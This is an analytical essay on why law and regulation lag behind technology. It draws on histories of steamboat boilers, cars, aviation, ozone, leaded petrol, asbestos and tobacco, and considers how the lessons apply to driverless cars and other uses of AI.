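Law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern. Lawyers call this the pacing problem. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) collects essays on the problem. In his chapter, Marchant gives two causes. Legislators write laws as if science and technology won't change, and legal institutions are themselves slowing down. American regulators, for instance, have to produce ever more analysis before they can issue a rule and defend it in court.

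A law can also fall behind by being too strict. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon found evidence that at least half of all chemicals cause some cancer in animals at very high doses, which made the rule unworkable. Courts refused to let regulators make exceptions for trivial risks, and Congress did not change the law until 1996.

Court cases can take so long that the market changes before they end. The US Justice Department sued Google over its dominance of internet search in 2020, and the judge decided on remedies in 2025. By then people were using chatbots to look things up. The Daily Economy's *Regulating Yesterday's Market* quotes the judge as writing that "the emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case". The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Vigilance in a Changing World* (2019) draws on the legal scholar Cristie Ford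 to argue that even a good rule works less well as firms innovate around it. A government that closes one gap may therefore have to close another a few years later.

Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, doubts that law has any general need to keep up with technology. Bennett Moses (2003) points out in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* that killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a new device. When the law is unclear, a court must still decide. In 1955 an English court had to settle when a contract accepted by telex, an early text message system, took effect. The rule for telephone calls differed from the rule for letters, and a telex resembled both. The judges chose the telephone rule without needing a new statute.

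Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, also objects to describing law and technology as being in a race, because this treats them as two objects whose progress someone could measure. Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no legal response. Others may need a special law, make it unclear how an existing rule applies, cause a rule to cover conduct it shouldn't or miss conduct it should cover, or remove the reason for a rule. Distinguishing these four problems is more useful than saying that the law is behind, because each needs a different response.

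*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law are already the best way to govern new technology, including ChatGPT and deepfakes. It also argues that laws passed in fear tend to protect established firms and suppress experiments.

Ogburn's case counts against that argument. Negligence law applied to factory accidents from the beginning, but the courts at first adapted it in favour of employers. Even after New York reformed its law on employers' liability, insurers paid in only about one of every eight injury cases reported to them. Existing law can therefore cover a harm for decades without controlling it. Bennett Moses allows for this, since she accepts that some technologies need special laws, but it is harder to reconcile with *Law Proofing the Future*.

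### When is adaptation in time?

A simple model brings these ideas together. Before institutions can control a harm, people have to notice it, agree on its cause, decide what to do, and enforce the decision. Adaptation is in time if

years to notice + years to agree + years to decide + years to enforce < years until the harm is entrenched.

A harm is entrenched when the damage is irreversible, or when so many people depend on the technology that it has become far harder to control. The window is the number of years before a harm becomes entrenched. The numbers below are illustrative.

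| Case | Notice | Agree | Decide | Enforce | Total | Window | In time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 10 | No |
| Legislature decides twice as fast | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 10 | No |
| Slower deployment | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 14 | 15 | Yes |
| Slower deployment, but the harm takes longer to notice | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 16 | 15 | No |
| Powers prepared in advance | 2 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 9 | 10 | Yes |

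A faster legislature is not enough in this example, because deciding takes only four of the 14 years. Slower deployment works by widening the window from 10 years to 15, but it may also mean that fewer people use the technology at first, so its harms take longer to appear. If noticing them then takes four years instead of two, the whole response takes 16 years and is still too late. This is Collingridge's dilemma again, since people learn about a technology's harms partly by using it.

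Which stage takes longest depends on the harm. When a machine crushed a worker's hand, the injury and its cause were obvious, so most of Ogburn's fifty years must have been spent deciding what to do. With a chemical that causes cancer decades later, noticing the harm and agreeing on its cause could take longer than all the other stages.

If AI spreads slowly, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, institutions have a wide window in which to adapt. But firms adapt by learning to use AI, which narrows the window for regulators, who have to learn to control it. If firms can reorganise in three years and regulators need 14, the window will close before regulators are ready. The evidence about speed is also mixed. Narayanan and Kapoor report in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that generative AI reached 40% of American adults within two years of the first mass-market product, while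 personal computers reached 20% within three. They doubt that AI is spreading faster, since a computer cost far more and people used AI for so few of their working hours.

The model doesn't account for the harm that builds up during the window, and a remedy that arrives in time can still come after many deaths. It also leaves out the possibility that a government can act before experts agree on the cause, at the risk of restricting something harmless.

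That risk gives waiting some value. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018) compares regulation to an investment that a firm can make now or postpone until it knows more. The comparison is reasonable for a harm that leaves a long time to respond. But waiting is valuable only while the government can still act later about as easily, and entrenchment removes that option.

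### Remedies for lag

Reformers have proposed several ways to shorten the lag. A sunset clause makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This helps mainly with outdated laws and does not help people notice new harms. A renewal deadline seems less effective if the law stays in force after the deadline passes. Marchant reports that Congress had missed its deadline for reauthorising every American environmental statute, yet the old laws remained in force. A weaker version is a compulsory review. California ordered carmakers in 1990 to start selling zero-emission vehicles and reviewed the rule every two years. The reviews let the state adjust the rule to what engineers could build, but they also led to repeated delays and gave companies a reason to push for more.

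In a regulatory sandbox, a firm tries out a product on a limited number of customers while a regulator watches and relaxes some of the usual rules. This could reveal common harms sooner, but it is a poor way to find rare ones. If a product seriously harms one user in 10,000 each year, a one-year trial with 1,000 users has only about a 10% chance of producing a single case. The trial would also miss harms that take more than a year to appear. Many applications from firms would show that they find sandboxes useful, but not that sandboxes catch dangers.

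Incident reporting has better evidence behind it, mostly from aviation. Parson notes that the industry carefully tracks failures that kill nobody, and that fatal accidents have declined for decades. Reporting can't explain the whole decline, because aircraft also have backup systems, standard designs and well-trained crews. Incident reporting would be harder for AI, because its users are far more numerous and varied than airlines, and many of its harms, such as an unfair loan refusal, leave no physical evidence.

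Standing expert bodies could help people agree on causes and decide more quickly. Parson would give them more authority, including some power to define which technologies a rule covers, and admits that this would move power from elected politicians to experts. Marchant cites a commission that Congress created in 1991 to choose which military bases to close. At least one study found that it resisted political pressure and decided efficiently. But choosing bases from a known list is much easier than judging an unfamiliar technology. Expert bodies can also become slow, as Marchant's account of American regulators shows.

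The most promising proposal is to prepare legal powers early. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock argue that governments should build the ability to regulate advanced AI before they know whether they will need it, because building it takes years. They recommend reporting requirements, protection for whistleblowers, government testing of new models, and legal definitions that officials can update without a new statute. Taxpayers would bear most of the cost, and the burden on AI companies would be small. In the model, this cuts the time for deciding and enforcing from seven years to two, which is enough to succeed without slowing the technology.

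Winter and Bullock argue for this approach but give no evidence that it has worked, and a regulator with strong powers may still decline to use them. The approach also moves the hardest political step earlier, because a legislature would have to fund inspectors and grant new powers before there were any victims to demand them. In Ogburn's example, thousands of workers were dying every year and Germany had already shown what to do, yet most American states took more than 25 years to follow.

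## Hazardous technologies that institutions brought under control

Hundreds of thousands of American workers died before workers' compensation was introduced. Optimists can point to better results with steamboat boilers, cars, airliners and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The harm from each is now well below its peak. It is harder to say how much of the improvement institutions caused.

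### Steamboat boilers

The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat came in 1816, nine years after Robert Fulton launched the first commercially successful steamboat. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* recounts what followed. In 1817 a panel appointed by Philadelphia's city council proposed pressure tests like those for gun barrels and two safety valves for every boiler, one locked so that the crew could not tamper with it. The state legislature ignored the proposal. Alabama and several other states later passed laws, but these achieved little because the boats travelled from state to state.

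Nobody knew for certain why boilers exploded. Some thought the water inside turned into an explosive gas, and others thought water pumped onto overheated metal flashed into steam. In 1830, after an explosion at Memphis killed perhaps sixty people, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for mechanics and inventors, to find the cause. It was the first time federal money had gone to private research. The investigators blew up boilers in a quarry and disproved both theories. They also showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. They recommended inspections, minimum standards and penalties, but Congress did not act until the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838, killing at least 150 people.

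The resulting law was weak. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi explain in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994) that it told inspectors to examine boilers twice a year but not what to look for. An inspector's only income was the five dollars that the boat's owner paid for each inspection, so he had little reason to fail anyone. Victims could cite an explosion in court as evidence of negligence, but they seldom sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them. The U.S. Congress soon printed a complaint that the act "falls far short" of protecting the public and that about 200 people had died within a year.

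Congress tried again in 1852. Inspectors now had to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times the working level, so that a weak boiler would leak instead of exploding. They could also order repairs and license engineers and pilots. Another run of disasters had helped the bill pass. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports more than 700 deaths in the preceding eight months, although the figures that Langlois and colleagues use imply only about 240 deaths from explosions on the western rivers in all of 1852. Steamboat owners in the West also supported a change, partly because they wanted the government to pay for inspections.

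Explosions on the western rivers killed 20.8 people per 100 million person-miles (counting passengers and crew) in 1831–38. After the toothless act of 1838, the rate fell by almost two thirds, to 7.4 in 1839–46. After the 1852 act, it fell from 9.6 in 1845–52 to 2.8 in 1853–60. These rates are averages of the yearly estimates in Langlois and colleagues' paper. Travel had been getting safer all along as craftsmen improved their boilers. Once Langlois and colleagues allowed for this trend, the 1838 act had no detectable effect, while the 1852 act had a large one. Explosions per mile were 77% below the level expected from the earlier trend in 1853, and 42% below it in 1860.

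This partly contradicts the historian John Burke, whose 1966 article *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* is the standard account. Langlois and colleagues read Burke as saying that an unregulated system failed until enlightened regulation replaced it, but they find that the system was already improving. Even their estimate for 1852 may overstate the law's effect, because pumps that kept boilers full while a boat stood at the dock had come into wide use shortly before, and low water at the dock was a common cause of explosions.

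Inspectors also made mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes how the Treasury put the Evans safety guard on hundreds of boats. The device apparently worked badly, engineers hated it, and their resistance had ended its use by the early 1860s. Other dangers remained. According to Scientific American's *Loss of Life by Steamboats in 1860*, explosions killed 138 people that year and collisions killed 308, nearly all of them when the *Lady Elgin* sank on Lake Michigan. The magazine blamed sailing vessels that carried no lights and called for another law.

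Institutions did bring boilers under control, but not reliably. Control came 36 years after the first deadly explosion, and each step in Congress followed a disaster that newspapers could not ignore. Bernhardt cites an estimate that explosions had killed 2,221 people by about 1848.

### Cars

In 1924 Herbert Hoover, then commerce secretary, called the first national conference on street and highway safety. Americans were dying at a rate of 18.2 per 100 million vehicle miles in the mid-1920s, according to National Safety Council figures that Langlois and colleagues reproduce. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), from NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, puts the 2025 rate at 1.10. The two organisations count deaths slightly differently, but the rate has fallen by roughly 94%. At the old rate, about 600,000 people would have died over the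 miles that Americans drove in 2025.

For four decades officials mostly tried to improve roads and drivers, and left the design of cars to manufacturers. That changed after the lawyer Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in 1965. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate committee in March 1966. Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act that September, and federal standards for seat belts and for steering columns that absorb the force of a crash soon followed. Nader's campaign and the company's investigation of him both helped to produce the law, and if General Motors had ignored him, Congress might have passed a weaker law or passed it later.

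People still dispute how much the act contributed, and the National Safety Council's figures show why.

| Period | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles at start and end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-1920s to 1967 | 18.2 to 5.5 | 2.8% |
| 1957 to 1967 | 6.0 to 5.5 | 0.8% |
| 1967 to 1987 | 5.5 to 2.6 | 3.6% |

If the long trend from the 1920s had continued, the rate in 1987 would have been about 3.1, so the actual rate was only 15% lower. But progress had nearly stopped in the decade before the act. If that slower trend had continued, the rate would have been about 4.7, so the actual rate was more than 40% lower. Neither figure isolates the act's effect, because the United States also lowered its speed limits in 1974 and doctors became better at treating the injured.

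The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case against the act in 1975. He argued that the new standards had not reduced deaths overall, because drivers who felt safer took more risks and harmed more pedestrians. Later work, including a 1984 study by Robert Crandall and John Graham, found some of this behaviour but concluded that the standards saved lives on balance. This conclusion seems more plausible, since a driver with a seat belt would have to become far more reckless to cancel out its benefit.

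Whether cars are under control depends on the standard. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025. The headline of the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) overstates the improvement, since the text calls the fatality rate the second lowest on record. The rate was 1.08 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2014 and was no lower eleven years later. Smart Cities Dive reports that deaths began to rise sharply in 2020, and that speeding, distraction and aggressive driving contributed. American society has greatly reduced the harm from cars, but it has also grown used to the deaths that remain.

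### Commercial aviation

In 1908 Thomas Selfridge, an army lieutenant flying with Orville Wright, became the first passenger to die in an aeroplane crash. The Air Commerce Act of 1926 made the federal government responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft and investigating accidents. The industry wanted these rules because it could not sell tickets to people who were afraid to fly. Steamboat owners, by contrast, had told the Treasury's investigators a century earlier that explosions were none of the government's business, and had refused to help them.

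Arnold Barnett of MIT has measured the results by dividing passenger deaths by boardings. In Barnett (2019), in *Airline Safety*, the more familiar measure of deaths per mile is "a troubled statistic". Most accidents happen near take-off or landing, so a longer flight adds many miles but little danger. MIT News and an item in MIT News on press coverage of his work give the worldwide series:

- 1968–77: one death per 350,000 boardings
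- 1978–87: one per 750,000
- 1988–97: one per 1.3 million
- 1998–2007: one per 2.7 million
- 2008–17: one per 7.9 million
- 2018–22: one per 13.7 million

The risk of dying on a commercial flight fell by a factor of 39 in about fifty years. It roughly halved every decade, and the pace didn't slow as flying became safer (Fortune, 2025). In 2017, four billion people flew on scheduled commercial flights and accidents killed seven. The risk is still far higher in some countries than in others, but it has also fallen in the countries with the worst records.

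Aviation became safer partly because the industry has a routine for learning from accidents. After a crash, investigators who neither run nor regulate airlines recover the flight recorders, work out what happened and publish recommendations that apply to every operator. Since the 1970s the industry has also collected reports of near misses. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had narrowly escaped the same mistake, but the warning had not been shared outside that company. The government then set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, because pilots were more likely to report their mistakes to an agency that could not punish them. Better engines and navigation also made flying safer, and Barnett's figures cannot show how much of the improvement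 came from them and how much from investigation.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply, and the software relied on one sensor at a time. The US regulator had left much of the work of certifying the plane to Boeing's own employees, and the pilots' manuals did not mention the software. A faulty reading led to a crash off Indonesia in October 2018. Investigators soon suspected the software, but the plane kept flying until a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash and other countries followed, but the United States did not ground it until two days after China. The US regulator let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing had changed the software to compare two sensors.

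Both crashes happened during Barnett's safest period, so they did not reverse the overall trend. They do show that the people who run a good safety system can weaken it when a manufacturer is in a hurry. Reports also help only if someone acts on them. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board then found that helicopters and airliners had come too close to each other there more than 15,000 times since late 2021.

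Aviation still comes closest to adapting reliably. A crash automatically leads to an investigation, so aviation no longer needs a campaigner like Ralph Nader to prompt one.

### The ozone layer

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift up to the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine breaks down ozone, the gas that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, without being used up, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland based their prediction on chemistry, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC sprays within a few years, but worldwide consumption recovered as industry found other uses for the gases.

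Scientists discovered the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985. *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone* (Wang, Solomon and colleagues, 2025) calls man-made chemicals its primary cause. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, thirteen years after the 1974 warning, and every country eventually ratified it.

The original treaty was too weak because it only required countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. But it also committed them to review the science regularly, and in 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out and to help poorer countries pay for the change. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, had opposed strict limits until it saw a market for substitutes. Many of those substitutes were powerful greenhouse gases, so governments agreed in 2016 to cut them as well.

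The treaty has worked. Countries have phased out almost 99% of the chemicals it controls, according to The Week's *What healing of the ozone layer means for climate crisis*. WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 ozone hole was one of the weakest since 1992. The missing ozone peaked at 36.7 million tons, compared with an average peak of 50.1 million in 1990–2010. One good year is weak evidence, because weather affects the hole. The Ozone Secretariat, which serves the treaty, links the shape of the 2026 hole to a strong and persistent polar vortex, the ring of winds around Antarctica. The decline in the chemicals themselves is better evidence. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their levels in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to levels before the hole appeared.

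The treaty came quickly by the standards of the other cases. If governments had taken 36 years to act, as they did with steamboats, they would have acted in 2010. But the ozone layer is recovering slowly. If policies stay as they are, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment. The Antarctic date is about 79 years after the treaty was adopted. The next assessment's executive summary has been published, and the full report is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

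The ozone problem is not fully solved either. Factories may still use the chemicals as ingredients in other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) finds that industrial emissions are slowing the recovery. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a WMO warning that scientists are losing their ability to track the recovery. Without measurements, governments might not notice if someone broke the rules.

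### What the successes had in common

The measures of harm in the table differ between cases. For aviation and ozone, the earlier figure dates from after the first rule because comparable older data are lacking.

| Hazard | First warning | First effective rule | Years between | Earlier harm | Later harm | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steamboat boilers | 1816, first deadly explosion | 1852 act | 36 | 9.6 deaths per 100 million person-miles (1845–52) | 2.8 (1853–60) | Research, pressure tests, better pumps |
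| Cars | 1924, national conference | 1966 act | 42 | 5.5 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles (1967) | 1.10 (2025) | Safer cars and roads, a scandal |
| Airliners | 1908, first passenger death | 1926 act | 18 | 1 death per 350,000 boardings (1968–77) | 1 per 13.7 million (2018–22) | Investigators, incident reports, nervous customers |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | 1974, Molina and Rowland | 1987 treaty | 13 | Average peak loss of 50.1 million tons of ozone (1990–2010) | 36.7 million tons (2025) | Few producers, substitutes, regular reviews |

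The starting dates are debatable. If we count from the first recorded American car death, in 1899, the delay for cars was 67 years. Some states and cities also had useful traffic rules long before 1966.

Visible harm helped in every case, though seeing ozone loss took instruments. Anyone could see a burst boiler or a wrecked plane. Visibility also distorted priorities, since exploding boilers drew more attention than vessels without lights. It was just as important that someone trace the harm to its cause. Congress could not have written sensible pressure tests in 1852 if it had still believed that boilers filled with explosive gas.

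Having few producers made control easier but was not essential, since inspectors managed to oversee hundreds of separately owned steamboats. With cars, a few manufacturers could fit seat belts, but millions of drivers decided whether to wear them and how fast to go, which may be why the death rate has stalled. Substitutes mattered most in protecting the ozone layer, because a company that could sell a replacement had less reason to defend CFCs. Nobody replaced boilers, cars or airliners, so engineers had to make them safer.

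Independent investigators made a lasting difference in aviation and ozone protection, where crash investigators and scientific panels keep working between crises. The Franklin Institute did its work well but then stopped. It printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and riverboat engineers kept arguing about theories it had disproved.

All of these societies also had time to repeat the cycle. Congress could replace the law of 1838, governments could tighten the treaty of 1987, and Boeing could redesign the MAX. They could do this only because each failure, however terrible for the victims, left the country able to try again.

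Another condition was that someone in the industry stood to gain from control. Airlines needed passengers to trust them, western boat owners wanted to stop paying for inspections, and DuPont had substitutes to sell. Carmakers saw little to gain, and their industry went longest without an effective federal rule.

None of these hazards shows that institutions adapt reliably from the start. Legislators acted after a conspicuous disaster, a scandal or an unexpected discovery, and they had usually ignored good advice before then. Ozone is the best case for the optimists because governments acted on a scientific forecast before most of the damage had happened, though a hole over Antarctica made the forecast much harder to dismiss. Later responses became more reliable once a permanent body had the staff and authority to deal with each new fault. People remember these cases because they ended fairly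 well, unlike those of lead, asbestos and tobacco.

### Driverless cars and other uses of AI

Driverless cars are the use of AI that most resembles these successes. A crash is visible, the car records what its sensors detected, and a few companies run the fleets. If a regulator stops the service, human drivers can replace it. The federal agencies that investigate ordinary crashes can investigate these too.

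The early results are good. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, published by Fortune in November 2026, reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence on injuries, but the evidence on deaths is weaker. At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, ordinary driving would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles. A fleet exactly as dangerous as the average would have one death or none about a fifth of the time by chance. Waymo will need several times as many miles to show how it compares on deaths.

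Fortune also describes how California barred Waymo from freeways on 11 November, after several of its cars had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year but kept its cars running on city streets.

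The state responded much faster than Congress ever did to boilers, because it treated a near miss as a reason to act. It could do so because Waymo needed its permission to operate. But if the cars are safer than human drivers on freeways, which the overall figures do not prove, the response put some people who switched to human drivers in more danger.

Because the cars share software, several of them made the same mistake in the same place, which a group of human drivers would be unlikely to do. Shared software also means that one good repair can correct the whole fleet, though the repair may take time. Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that one of the two faults recalled in November had no fix yet.

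Most other uses of AI meet fewer of the conditions. A hospital's diagnostic software has a known supplier, and the hospital can go back to its old procedure. But a patient who dies after a missed warning might have died anyway, so someone has to compare many patients to find the fault. If an employer's software unfairly rejects job applicants, each applicant sees only one rejection and may not know that software was involved.

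General chatbots are harder still. Regulators can start with the few companies that make the leading models, but each model has thousands of uses, and the company may never learn what happened after a conversation ended. The small number of producers helps much less with open-weight models, because nobody can withdraw every copy the way regulators grounded the MAX. With enough records, an investigator could still trace some of the harm. The last condition, time to repeat the cycle, depends on the harm. An employer can replace a bad hiring tool with a better one, but a society might not get a second chance after an engineered pandemic.

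## Hazards left uncontrolled for decades, and what past cases can prove

Leaded petrol, asbestos and cigarettes kept harming people for decades after scientists or officials had given good warning. The United States and Britain eventually reduced the harm from all three, so their main failure was acting too late. Both countries made other technologies much safer in the same period, which suggests that a society can handle one hazard well and another badly.

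### Leaded petrol

In 1921 Thomas Midgley, a researcher at General Motors, found that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel burns unevenly. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923, although doctors had long known that lead was poisonous and a chemist had warned the US Public Health Service about the compound in 1922. In October 1924 five workers died after exposure to the compound at a refinery in New Jersey. The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted in 1925 that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed.

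The manufacturer suspended sales that year while a government committee investigated. The committee had only a few months, too little time for slow poisoning to appear. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that prolonged use might still harm the public and asked Congress to pay for more research. Congress did not, so the industry paid for most of it for four decades. Much of this research came from Robert Kehoe, the industry's designated spokesman according to Needleman's *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe* (1998). Kehoe taught that lead occurred naturally in the body and was harmless below a fairly high level. Few independent scientists had the data to contradict him until 1965, when the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that Americans carried far more lead than their preindustrial ancestors.

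Needleman observes that it took two years to put lead into petrol and 60 to take it out. Lead's effect on health was only one reason for removing it. American carmakers began fitting catalytic converters in 1975 to reduce other pollutants, and lead ruins them. Regulators had removed almost all the lead from American petrol by 1986, and Europe had banned it by 2000, according to the website Environmental History. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars, though some small aircraft still use leaded fuel.

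McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimated that lead had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of about 824 million points, or an average of 2.6 points each. People born between 1966 and 1970, more than forty years after the first warnings, lost the most, an average of 5.9 points.

National blood tests began only in 1976, so McFarland and colleagues estimated earlier children's exposure from sales of leaded petrol. They then estimated the effect on IQ using studies of children in several countries. The total includes lead from paint and pipes, though they consider petrol the main source from the 1940s to the late 1980s. The exact figure is uncertain, but exposure was clearly widespread. A survey in 1976–80 found more than 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood in 99.8% of young American children,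 according to *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century*. The current American threshold for intervention is 3.5 micrograms. In 2024 McFarland's team also linked childhood lead to poorer mental health, with the greatest losses among people born between 1965 and 1980, according to Duke Today's *20th Century Lead Exposure Damaged American Mental Health* (2024).

### Asbestos

In 1898 British factory inspectors reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) treats this as the first clear and credible warning. By 1930 doctors had documented asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, among factory workers. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931, but they applied to certain manufacturing processes and did little for the shipyard and building workers who later made up many of the victims.

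Researchers established a link between asbestos and lung cancer in the 1950s. In 1960, researchers reported a link with mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually appears decades after exposure. Britain banned the last type of asbestos in 1999, and a ban across the European Union took effect in 2005. Mesothelioma still kills about 2,200 people a year in Britain, mostly because of exposure before the ban. The World Health Organization estimates that exposure to asbestos at work causes more than 200,000 deaths a year worldwide, and several countries still mine it.

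A delay of 101 years is slightly misleading, because the inspectors had warned that dust damaged the lungs, and nobody then knew about mesothelioma. Counting from 1960, Britain took 39 years. The European Environment Agency's preface has the same ambiguity, saying both that asbestos took people by surprise and that they had a credible warning in 1898.

### Tobacco

In 1950 Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill in Britain, and Ernst Wynder and Evarts Graham in the United States, reported that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. American tobacco companies responded in 1954 by promising in newspaper advertisements to pay for research into smoking and health. For decades they used that research to suggest that scientists had not settled whether smoking caused lung cancer. "Doubt is our product," an executive at Brown & Williamson wrote in a 1969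 memo.

The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Congress required a mild warning on packets the next year and ended cigarette advertising on radio and television in 1971. Most laws against smoking in workplaces and restaurants came much later, and the Food and Drug Administration gained authority over tobacco only in 2009. The share of American adults who smoke fell from 42% in 1965 to about 11% in 2023. But the World Health Organization estimates that tobacco still kills more than seven million people worldwide each year.

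The case of tobacco partly supports Thierer, because many smokers quit after they learned of the danger and social norms turned against smoking. But nicotine is addictive and most smokers had started young, so many found it very hard to stop by the time they understood the risk.

### Why control took so long

The delays look long beside the 13 to 42 years that governments took to control boilers, cars, airliners and ozone-depleting chemicals.

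| Hazard | Early warning | Weak first response | Effective control | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol, United States | 1922, a chemist's letter | 1926, committee allows sales | 1986, almost all lead removed | 64 |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898, factory inspectors | 1931, dust rules for some factories | 1999, full ban | 101 |
| Cigarettes, United States | 1950, studies of cancer patients | 1965, warning on packets | Gradual, with smoking down by about three quarters by 2023 | More than 50 |

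All three hazards did much of their harm slowly. If a disease takes 30 years to appear and use of the product doubles every ten years, then by the time the first patients fall ill, eight times as much of the product is in use as when they were exposed. A ban at that point cannot help people whose earlier exposure will make them ill, which is why asbestos deaths have continued for so long after the bans.

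The causes were also hard to prove. Lung cancer can have several, and a child who loses five IQ points has no way of knowing it, so researchers had to compare large groups of people, which took time and money. American courts eventually made asbestos companies pay their victims, and the largest company, Johns-Manville, filed for bankruptcy in 1982. But by then millions of workers had been breathing the dust for decades.

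A few companies made large profits from each product, while the victims were numerous, scattered and often unaware that the product had harmed them. The companies therefore had both the money and the motive to fight controls. To keep selling, they only had to persuade legislators that the science was unsettled, not prove that their products were safe.

Companies can delay regulation even without lying, because they usually study a product before anyone else does. Coria, Kristiansson and Gustavsson (2026), in *How the uneven and sequential production of chemical knowledge shapes chemical regulation*, point out that early evidence about asbestos came from company records and workplace health investigations, decades before outside scientists gave it much attention. Company studies in the 1960s and 1970s likewise found that PFAS, a group of chemicals used in non-stick pans and firefighting foam,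 harmed animals and workers, but independent research expanded only after lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny in the early 2000s. By then the United States had had an environmental regulator for thirty years, so the problem outlasted the institutions of the 1920s.

Since 2021 the European Union has required companies to give notice of the safety studies they plan for certain regulatory applications, which makes it harder to hide a bad result. Coria and colleagues found too little evidence to say whether this has given regulators more complete information.

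### Sixty years of slow wages

Adjustment can bring hardship even when the outcome is good. In a 2009 paper on British wages during the Industrial Revolution, the economic historian Robert Allen found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen called the earlier period "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory workers in 1845.

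If wages had kept pace with output, they would have been about 30% higher in 1840 than they were. The Industrial Revolution, which many people remember as proof that machines make workers richer, did make them richer over 120 years, but most people who worked during the first 60 gained little. A person who started work in 1780 could have spent a whole career waiting for gains that went mostly to later generations.

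Institutions may not have been the main cause of the pause. Allen argues that the new machinery increased the demand for capital, which raised profits, and that wages caught up once manufacturers had reinvested enough of them. If he is right, much of the later improvement came from the economy rather than from new laws. Wars and rapid population growth also affected wages. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, calculated that wages rose considerably faster than in the series Allen used. But if Allen's figures are even roughly right, the transition fails the test of bearable cost for many workers, even though their great-grandchildren were better off.

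### The European Environment Agency's late lessons

The European Environment Agency has compiled the largest collection of such failures. Its 2001 report has 14 case studies, including ones on asbestos, radiation and the ozone layer. The agency asked specialists to date the early warnings, describe how people used them, and set out the costs and benefits of what followed. According to the report's preface, lack of political will seems to have mattered even more than lack of trustworthy information. That explanation fits asbestos well. With leaded petrol, the two causes are harder to separate, because the government chose not to pay for research and so depended on the industry's information.

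The second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol and second-hand tobacco smoke, among other cases. Its editor chose the topics with an editorial team, an advisory board, the agency's scientific committee and the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy of environmental health scientists. Most authors already knew their case well, and some had been involved in it. The agency says that most of its cases are "false negatives", in which people had a warning and took no preventive action. Because the reports mostly collect failures, they are good evidence of how institutions fail but can't show how often they do.

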